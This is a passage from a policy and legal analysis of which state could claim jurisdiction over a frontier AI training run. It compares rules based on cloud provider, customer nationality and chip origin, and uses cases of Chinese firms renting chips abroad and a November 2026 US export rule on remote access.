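The figures give a rough estimate of how much the provider rule adds. If only the US and China joined an agreement, about 2 million chips would be outside their territory by the earlier estimate, enough for 31 clusters like the one in the example. If the shares in the table apply to those chips, US and Chinese companies would operate 53% of them, and the rest would fill about 15 clusters. If every unidentified operator were also American or Chinese, three clusters would be left. These counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more because they mix three datasets with different definitions. Under either assumption,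 the provider rule would cover at least half, but not all, of the clusters that the territorial rule misses.

### What a provider can find out

The case for giving cloud companies a legal role comes mainly from Heim and colleagues. They compare these companies to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments, and to airlines, which must check passengers and refuse to carry some of them. Very few cloud companies can host a frontier training run, and each serves several AI developers, so a regulator would supervise fewer firms than under most such schemes. Heim and colleagues want providers to protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and cut off those that break the rules.

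Providers can do the first part of the checking with their own invoices, which set the upper limit that Heim and colleagues call a "compute budget". For the run in the example, at the chips' rated speed, it is

64,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer gets only 40% of that in practice, but the provider can tell from the contract, before the first day, that the customer will be able to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The host state won't know this unless somebody tells it. A customer could hide the total by renting for two weeks at a time and renewing, so the provider would have to add up the hours across contracts.

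The budget and the invoice would be the same whether the developer used the 2 × 10^26 FLOP it actually gets on a single model or on five models at 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, each of them below the limit. To tell the difference, the provider needs to know which chips were working together. Traffic between machines is good evidence, because chips training one model constantly exchange results. The provider can also get a closer estimate of the total compute from counters on the chips that record completed instructions, or from the rate at which data moves in and out of the chips' memory.

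Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they intend to run. The provider would compare the declaration with its measurements and investigate any mismatch. This seems a sensible way to use imperfect software, since a wrong classification would lead the provider to question the customer rather than immediately report to the government.

Without access to the customer's code and data, even a diligent provider normally can't tell whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. It also can't tell from its own records whether a run began on another company's cluster and continued from an imported checkpoint. Recent chips, including the H100, have secure areas that can confirm a statement about a computation without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues hope customers will eventually use them to prove such facts, but developers haven't yet shown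 that this works for frontier training in normal commercial use.

Providers may also be wrong about who the customer is, because a company in N can rent through a new firm with a harmless name in a third country. Heim and colleagues recommend the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which means tracing the people or companies that ultimately own the customer. This is expensive, but very few customers at this scale would need tracing.

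Under one enforcement proposal, a provider would refuse to supply large amounts of computing power until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. The provider could also slow or stop a job under way. It usually can't see which model is running, so to block a particular model it would have to suspend the whole account.

Providers still have conflicts of interest. They earn money from the customers they would be policing, and some have close financial ties to AI developers. Heim and colleagues therefore want spot checks on providers and possibly licences for them. They acknowledge that they haven't examined in detail how such a scheme would work legally across borders.

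### The US proposal on foreign cloud customers

The US came close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, to implement two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and quickly moving on to new ones. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added large training runs.

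Under the proposal, each provider would have to verify the identity of its foreign customers, keep records of them, and report any transaction it knew could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues give the threshold in the AI order as 10^26 operations on a frontier-scale cluster. If P were the US and the rule were in force, the provider in the example would have to report the developer from N.

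Under the proposal, a cloud provider wouldn't have to stop a foreign customer's training run. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict accounts, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the government would have no explicit authority to make a provider halt training because someone might misuse the model later.

Under the 2021 order, a "United States person" includes a company organised under US law and its foreign branches, but not a subsidiary separately incorporated abroad. Commenters on an early version of the proposal had argued that extending the term to foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the order. The proposal does cover foreign resellers, which are foreign companies that hold an account with a US provider and sell its service on. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*,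 a law firm's summary, explains that the US provider would be responsible for its resellers' compliance as well as its own. A subsidiary in H would seem to be a reseller if it sold its American parent's service, but might not be if it owned and ran its own cluster.

Cloud companies objected strongly. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" and that the rule would harm customers' privacy and ultimately national security. Much of the opposition was to the proposal's breadth, because it would require checks on every foreign customer, even those renting a single small server. This objection is weaker against a treaty on frontier training, which could exempt all but a handful of customers.

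Commerce appears neither to have finished the proposed rule nor to have withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws that draws on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The AI order, which was the basis for reporting training runs, was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the US Code. The 2021 order survived, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13* (2025) names it among the orders on the continuing cyber emergency. The November 2026 chip rule has a narrower check than the proposal, requiring hardware suppliers to ask whether a data center's customers come from China or certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

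### Ways around the provider rule

The simplest way to avoid P's law is to rent from a provider of another nationality. Commenters warned in 2021 that American restrictions would send foreign customers to foreign cloud companies, and Heim and colleagues accept that a country acting alone risks driving both customers and providers to places with less oversight. For the next few years, this risk is limited because few companies can supply 64,000 advanced chips at once, and most of the known candidates are American. Over a longer period, a ban would create demand for providers from non-member states, and those providers could grow as long as they could buy chips. Heim and colleagues suggest making access to advanced chips depend on joining the scheme, so the provider rule would need support from hardware controls.

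A developer can also own its cluster. Heim and colleagues define a provider to include a company that supplies computing power only to itself, so that a company can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. This works within one country, but across borders it only makes the developer the provider, and if N is outside the agreement, no member can claim jurisdiction based on the provider's nationality. Self-supply also means that the records are no longer kept by an independent company, but by the one that wants the run to succeed. However, buying and installing 64,000 chips takes longer than renting them and gives other states more chances to notice.

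The hardest problem is the local subsidiary. Even if P clearly has authority over the parent and the parent obeys, the subsidiary may not carry out the order. In the 1960s the French subsidiary of Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, agreed to supply trailers that the buyer meant to sell to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to have the contract cancelled. The subsidiary's French directors, a minority on its board, went to court instead. In 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of an administrator to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers.

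If the parent company can control the cluster remotely, P can have the developer's access cut off even when the subsidiary won't cooperate. When the parent's staff in P cut off that access, P is regulating what its own company does on its own territory, which is a much stronger legal position than giving orders to a company incorporated in H.

H can remove this advantage by requiring local control. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a cloud company that offers Microsoft's services from French data centers and aims to protect customers' data from foreign law. If H required a similar arrangement for every large cluster, P's company would still license the software and send updates, but a company from H would hold the keys and manage the accounts. The provider rule would then assign the run to H, even though almost everything the cluster ran on came from P.

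## Jurisdiction by the nationality of the customer

A third possible rule assigns a training run to the state of the firm that directs it, which in the example is N. Moving the chips or hiring a different cloud company makes no difference. If H requires a local company to hold the keys to the cluster, the run still belongs to N, because the customer hasn't changed.

The rule is appealing because the developer makes the important decisions. The developer chooses the size of the run, pays for it and keeps the weights, whereas the provider usually can't see what the chips are computing.

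### Binding a developer and refusing one

A member state can use the customer's nationality to bind its own developers wherever they train. States have long exercised this kind of jurisdiction over their nationals abroad. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored a US court's orders to come home and testify. The Supreme Court upheld fines of $60,000 against him in 1932, and the government could collect them from his American property without help from France. An AI developer usually has even more within its home state's reach, including its offices, its staff and eventually the model weights. A member's developer therefore can't escape a limit by renting compute from a host outside the agreement, which it could do under the territorial rule.

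A member can't bind N's developer in this way. It can only order a company under its authority to refuse the developer service. That company could be a data center operator on its soil, a cloud company with headquarters there, or a firm that sells chips. The developer's nationality determines whom the company must turn away, but it isn't the source of the member's authority. If H and P both stay out of the agreement and the chips are already in H, a member has no company to which it can give that order.

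Refusal also requires someone to work out which customers come from N. Recent experience with Chinese developers suggests that this is difficult.

### Chinese developers on rented chips

No agreement on training exists yet, so nobody has rented chips to avoid one. The closest parallel is Chinese developers renting advanced chips abroad that they can't import. Chip companies and their lawyers generally treated this as legal until a US rule of November 2026.

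One of the best-documented cases is in Jakarta. Hindustan Times' *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, traces about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips from the seller to the user. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, began negotiating with the Indonesian telecom company Indosat in mid-2024. Indosat bought 32 racks for about $100 million, but only after it had secured a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The Journal found no evidence that the deals broke US law. INF said it does no military research, and Indosat said INF has no physical access to the chips.

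ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has rented chips through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes Spring's contract with Nscale, a British cloud company, for chips in Norway. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

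Aolani Cloud planned a much larger cluster in Malaysia, where it has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, it planned to add 36,000 B200 chips at a cost of about $2.5 billion. At the rated speeds listed in National Law Review (2026), a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster would match about 82,000 H100s. It could finish the example run in about 70 days, whereas INF's chips in Jakarta would need about a year and a half just to reach 10^26 FLOP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that banks stopped about $500 million of credit after the November rule, so the Malaysian cluster may never open.

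Evidence about Tencent, another Chinese technology company, comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) describes a reported five-year, $7 billion lease across several Oracle data centers in South-east Asia. Reuters couldn't verify the deal, and it may since have fallen through. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* notes that nobody has named the chips, and mentions an earlier Tencent deal, worth more than $1.2 billion, for Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, Tencent has also reportedly agreed to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at an Nscale site in Indonesia due to open in early 2027.

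The claims about DeepSeek are weaker. An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had tried to obtain chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia and was seeking remote access to data centers there. The official wouldn't say whether DeepSeek had succeeded, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, U.S. official says* (2025).

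### The allegation about Moonshot AI

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the Beijing developer Moonshot AI of using restricted chips, probably to train its models. He also alleged that Moonshot had used the outputs of an Anthropic model to develop its new Kimi K3. Moonshot didn't comment at the time.

Accounts of the accusation differ on how Moonshot obtained Nvidia chips, which matters for jurisdiction. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios alleged Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used similar hardware in Thailand. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the acquired servers were themselves in Thailand. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe* describes remote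 access through a Thai facility. If Moonshot rented the chips, a cloud company could have refused it service, but if Moonshot owned them, there was no cloud provider to give orders to, though it may have had a landlord.

CNBC, the source for both Infobae and UA.News, reported in November that Moonshot had also discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. If these were B200s, they would take a little over five months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Two of CNBC's four sources said Moonshot mainly wanted to run finished models for its users, while another knew of interest in training. None said Moonshot had closed a deal.

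Moonshot signed a $150 million contract in Indonesia for a cluster of B300 chips, then reportedly withdrew after the US rule came out. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) also reports that Moonshot had agreed to pay about 50% up front, instead of the usual 15%. The US has no jurisdiction over Moonshot based on nationality, but it could still disrupt the deal by threatening the supply of American chips.

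### Who rented from Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the US blacklisted in November 2026, started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* notes that the listing reflects a concern about violations. The listing doesn't establish that Megaspeed committed any.

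The public evidence is clearer about who financed Megaspeed than about who used its chips. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, reportedly provided financing through Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. The US blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. Tencent says it has never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed, according to Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

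Apex's loan doesn't show that Alibaba trained anything on Megaspeed's machines, because a lender isn't necessarily a customer. But a lender with a claim on the whole business might be able to influence Megaspeed's choice of customers. To identify those customers, investigators would need to see Megaspeed's contracts and then find out who owned the companies that signed them. Megaspeed's suppliers are a poorer source of this information. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. By then Nvidia had been selling to Megaspeed for up to two years.

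### Five tests of a firm's nationality

Even with the contracts, someone has to decide which state each customer belongs to. Incorporation and headquarters are possible tests, as they are for providers. The control test has three versions:

- Ultimate parent: the state where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters.
- 50% ownership: the state whose people and companies together hold at least half the shares.
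- Practical control: the state whose people or companies actually decide what the firm trains.

Suppose three firms, all incorporated in a member state S, each try to rent the 64,000 chips in H. The first is a wholly owned subsidiary of N's developer, with a small office in S. The second is a joint venture managed from S. N's developer holds 49% of it and supplies the training software, and an investor from S holds the other 51%. The third is a new company whose founders and engineers are citizens of N who have moved to S. The founders own all the shares, and most of its funding is a loan from investors in N.

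| Test | Subsidiary | 49% joint venture | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | S | S | S |
| Headquarters | S, or N if the office is a formality | S | S |
| Ultimate parent | N | S | S, as it has no parent |
| 50% ownership | N | S | N by citizenship, S by residence |
| Practical control | N | N, if its developer directs the training | Depends on the terms of the loan |

An incorporation test misses all three firms and also gives a strange answer for ByteDance itself, whose top company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. An ownership test does little better for ByteDance, which said in a 2024 court petition that global institutional investors held 58% of its shares, its founder 21% and its employees 21%. ByteDance is Chinese under a headquarters test. The US rule of November 2026 uses the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent, which gives the expected result for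 both ByteDance and Spring.

Any ownership test is weak because N's developer can set its stake in the joint venture just below the threshold. The exact wording also matters. US sanctions extend to companies in which sanctioned owners together hold 50% or more, while the British test requires more than 50%, so a company exactly half owned by sanctioned parties meets only the US test.

A lower ownership threshold would cover more companies. The 2024 US law on TikTok covers companies with headquarters in a "foreign adversary" country, companies in which owners from such a country hold at least 20%, and anyone under the direction or control of either. It would cover the subsidiary and the joint venture if N were listed as an adversary. But at 20%, many ordinary businesses would count as foreign. Indosat, a joint venture of Qatari and Hong Kong companies, might belong to three states at once.

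Practical control is the most accurate test but the hardest to prove. Useful evidence would include who can dismiss the managers, who wrote the training software, who holds the passwords and who will receive the weights, but a provider can see little of this. A workable rule could presume a nationality from headquarters, ultimate parent and a fairly low ownership threshold, then let regulators show control in the remaining cases. Customers would have to answer questions about ownership and control before getting access. The customer checks in the US rule already cover ownership and control, and according to National Law Review, a data center's failure to provide enough information counts as a warning sign.

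The new firm could still answer every question about its shares honestly and pass. Its money is harder to explain away. At $2.80 per chip-hour, the price that Tom's Hardware gives for H100s on a one-year contract, the run in the example costs

64,000 × 90 × 24 × $2.80 ≈ $390 million.

A company that is a few months old and has no revenue didn't earn the money for a training run of this size. A provider would probably learn more by asking who is paying than by reading the shareholder register, although a loan from N doesn't prove that the lender will get the weights.

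### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Nvidia had begun to apply its own nationality rule. CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the company would not currently sell to buyers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*. The Financial Times had earlier reported a slightly different rule, under which cloud companies must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. In that version, the rule applied worldwide but only to future contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia hasn't confirmed the 51% figure, as Infobae's *Nvidia exigió que más de la mitad de sus ventas de nube* (2026) notes.

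A rule based on share of chips and one based on share of sales can give different results for the same provider. Spring accounts for 73% of Nscale's revenue, which would break the sales rule if the rule applied to old contracts and Nvidia treated a Singapore subsidiary as Chinese. The reports don't specify how Nvidia determines nationality.

The policy has a more basic flaw as a limit on training, because it caps the share of chips rented to Chinese customers and not the number. A provider with 128,000 chips could rent a Chinese developer 64,000, enough for the run in the example, without exceeding 50%. Under the 51% version, it would need about 131,000 chips to rent out that many. A provider with 1,000 chips would break the rule by renting 600 to Chinese companies, although no run on its cluster could come near the threshold. The policy probably does more to stop cloud companies from being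 built mainly for Chinese customers than to limit training. A Singapore provider told the Financial Times that it was very hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US.

Nvidia has an advantage over most governments here because its customers want more chips. Infobae, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia staff visit data centers, check contracts and interview end users, and that more than half of the company's former customers in Asia failed a first review. Nvidia has no comparable power over chips it has already sold, and it could drop the policy at any time.

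### The engineers' nationality

A member could also regulate the individuals who run the training. Since October 2022, for example, the US has restricted its citizens and residents from helping to make certain advanced chips in China. A treaty could similarly require members to forbid their nationals from working on a run above the limit, whoever employs them. This would be useful because few people have experience of training at that scale, but it wouldn't stop N's developer from using engineers from N.

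The engineers' nationality is much less useful for deciding where a run belongs. ByteDance has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, and INF's founder is a Chinese-born American citizen. A run with engineers from a dozen countries would have a dozen responsible states. Using the majority's nationality wouldn't help much, since one new hire could change the answer, and a laboratory in a member state could become foreign by employing too many immigrants.

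The engineers' place of work is a more practical basis for jurisdiction, because a member can order anyone on its territory to stop sending commands to a cluster, whatever their nationality. In the example, however, all the engineers work in N.

### When a developer moves

A member's developer might move to N to escape the limit. It can incorporate a new parent company there within days, but moving its managers and researchers takes longer. Once the company has genuinely moved, the member can no longer claim jurisdiction over it based on nationality, though it can still regulate the staff, offices and computers that stay behind.

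A treaty could slow this down by borrowing a rule from tax law. Under section 7874 of the US Internal Revenue Code, a foreign company that takes over an American one can still count as American if the American company's former owners hold at least 80% of the foreign company and the group has no substantial business in its new home. The treaty could treat a departing developer the same way, or keep applying the limit to it for a fixed number of years. N would probably object that the company was now N's national.

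Manus, an AI start-up that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export-control law, so a state may still claim authority over a company that has left. The data center company DayOne, which leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix in Malaysia, was the offshore arm of the Chinese operator GDS until a rebranding in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), and GDS is still an investor.

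If N's developer really moves to a member state, the agreement covers one more developer, and members should welcome that. The danger is that the developer moves only on paper, and the new company rents chips as a member's firm and sends the weights to its old owners. The member state can fine that company, but the company may have no assets to pay the fine.

Arbitrators have dealt with a similar tactic. In 2011 Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company, then used an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packets. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because Philip Morris had restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable. A treaty on training could include the same principle, so that a move made mainly to get around the limit would not count. Regulators would have to prove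 the motive, though, perhaps within the 45 days that the run in the example takes to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The timing of the nationality check also matters. If a provider checks only when the customer signs, N's developer can buy the customer during the run, on day 40 for example. To prevent this, the contract would need to require notice of any change of ownership and let the provider suspend access until it had checked the new owner. These checks should continue until the customer has collected the weights, because someone who buys the customer on day 91 gets the finished model without having rented any chips.

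## Jurisdiction by the origin of the chips

If H, P and N all stay out of an agreement, no member can claim the run through the data center, the cloud company or the customer. The chips are one more connecting factor. American companies supply the designs, the design software or some of the factory equipment behind almost every advanced AI chip, and the United States claims lasting authority over where those chips go and who uses them. In the example, a claim like this would give authority over the run to Q, whose company designed the chips and has no other part in the run.

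The US claim goes well beyond ordinary export control, in which a state decides what leaves its own ports. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's chips, and they can travel from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the US.

### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule covers goods made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if the manufacturer used American software or technology, or equipment designed in the US. For an advanced chip, BIS looks at how it was made and at where it is going or who it is for. If both fall within the rule, shipping the chip from Taiwan requires a US licence, just as shipping it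 from California would.

The rule dates from 1959. It became a major tool in 2020, when BIS used it to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. BIS applied it to AI chips in October 2022 and revised those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the revised rule required a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they were going to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. China is on that list, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips.

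US authority also continues after the sale. BIS regulates reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which include a change in an item's user or use within the same country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a covered chip stays under US rules even after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

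BIS has enforced this rule against at least one company. In April 2023 Seagate, a California-run maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives that it had made abroad using equipment covered by the rule. Seagate had managers and assets in the US that the government could reach. A foreign company may have neither, and BIS's main tool against it is the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts a company off from further American technology.

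Jurisdiction based on the origin of the chips has a weak basis in international law. The American ban of 1982 on equipment for the Soviet Union, which led to the Sensor case in The Hague, also covered products that independent European firms made with American technology. The European Communities protested that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The US can reply that it is protecting its security, or that buyers accept its conditions when they buy. The second argument is good against the buyer who signed the contract, but weaker against a later owner who never agreed to the conditions.

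### Why renting was not an export

For years Chinese companies could use rented chips because BIS treated renting as a service. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

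In the example, the exporter ships 64,000 chips to H, perhaps with a licence. The provider then sends N only the results. On the old view, only the shipment to H was an export, and that would still be true if a Chinese developer took N's place.

The 2009 advice made sense before the AI boom, when few people thought of computing capacity as a strategic good. The October 2023 rule did not expressly extend to computing capacity. Demand for chips then rose sharply in South-east Asia, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

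### The rule of November 2026

The policy changed with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

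The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, with "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center serving companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Group D:5. The requirement applies when the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to those companies. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't forbid these rentals outright.

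BIS still regulates the movement or transfer of hardware, but whether that act is unlawful depends on who will use the computing power afterwards. In effect, the chips carry a restriction on customers. The restriction applies even when a customer rents through an intermediary, and it also covers a customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company.

In the example, the rule would apply only if N were on the list. It does not depend on whether N has joined an agreement on training or on what the developer wants to train. Treaty drafters could replace the list with a list of non-member states, though they would need a state willing to enforce it.

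National Law Review interprets the rule as not covering computing power rented from a US data center, because the chips there haven't been exported. A Chinese developer would therefore need a licence under section 744.24 to rent a cluster in Norway, but not to rent one in Texas on the same terms. The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, which was not finalized, would have required the Texas provider to report the run.

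### What 12 million TPP buys

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 is rated at about 989.5 trillion operations at 16 bits, which gives 15,832 TPP. National Law Review divides 12 million by this figure and finds that 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold. At the useful speed assumed for the example, about 40% of the rated one, a year's work by such a cluster comes to

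758 × (4 × 10^14) × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

It would therefore need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The clusters in the previous section are far above the threshold:

| Cluster | Millions of TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 | 1 | 1 year | 10.5 years |
| INF's 32 racks in Jakarta | 83 | 7 | 8 weeks | 18 months |
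| The 64,000 H100s in the example | 1,013 | 84 | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s | 1,296 | 108 | 3.5 days | 35 days |

(The Jakarta figures assume that each chip performs like a B200.)

BIS set the threshold low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, but nobody enforced it, and the new rule formally repeals it. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, a cluster at the new threshold draws less than one megawatt. Satellites reliably detect only clusters that draw ten megawatts or more, so BIS will have to find most clusters at the threshold through paperwork.

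The threshold is set by computing speed rather than total computation. This makes the rule easier to apply than a cap on total FLOP, because the provider knows when it signs the contract whether it needs a licence. The threshold also covers companies that only want to run trained models, which BIS intends because it wants to restrict both training and running models.

A threshold of 12 million TPP would be much too low for a treaty concerned only with frontier training. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, or roughly 500 million TPP. A threshold at that level would exempt nearly every commercial customer, but a developer could stay below it and still reach 10^26 FLOP by training for longer.

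The law firms' summaries also leave some doubt about whose computing power to add up. WilmerHale describes the total as the computing power that all restricted companies receive at a data center or across linked data centers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount provided to "a" restricted company. If two Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s at one site, the provider needs a licence if their computing power is combined, but not if each customer is counted separately.

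### Knowledge and the customer's customers

Jones Day explains that "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. A chip supplier that suspects its Malaysian buyer is filling a building for a Chinese tenant therefore takes a legal risk if it doesn't ask.

BIS expects suppliers to obtain, and be able to produce, information about how a data center checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data center operator that doesn't know who uses the machines in its building may therefore have trouble getting more.

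The checks are broader than the licence requirement. For example, a supplier should discover through them that a Chinese developer owns 49% of a Singapore joint venture, even if the venture doesn't count as Chinese under the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests, which it may not. Whether the supplier needs a licence would then depend on whether the venture is renting the chips "for" its Chinese shareholder. BIS says it wants to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", so a supplier would be unwise to check only the headquarters address.

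BIS can also tell a company in writing that specified shipments need a licence. This could be useful against a particular training run, because BIS could tell the supplier about the risk rather than having to prove what the supplier already knew.

### Chips already in the building

A rule limited to new shipments would not cover the many relevant chips that left the factory years ago. BIS covers them by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if nobody touches the machine.

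Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 for local banks. In January 2027 it signs a contract to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. Although the chips don't move, the operator needs a US licence, because the contract gives a company with a Chinese parent access to a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million. The licence requirement can apply to whoever owns or operates the data center, including someone who had no part in importing the chips. For shipments made without a licence from 19 November 2026 onwards, the supplier must warn the recipient that this requirement may apply later.

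A data center that was providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies before publication has 90 days to obtain a licence if its operator wants to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". The period ends on 17 February 2027, and applying by then isn't enough, so the operator depends on BIS deciding in time.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't define "significant" here or identify the prohibition that the licence would release an operator from. "Significant" probably refers to the 12 million threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) locates the clause in section 744.24(b)(3). The clause is poorly timed to limit training, because a Chinese developer that started the example run the day before publication would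 finish before the period expired.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop, needs no licence because BIS considers these systems less dangerous. The software must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" existing things, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A company relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

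The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but providers usually can't see whether a customer's code qualifies. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips for TikTok's recommendations and use them to train a language model at night. The word "exclusively" makes this a clear violation but doesn't help anyone detect it. The traffic and power measurements that Heim and colleagues describe might reveal it, though training a big recommender can look like training any other large model.

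### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with the agency. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

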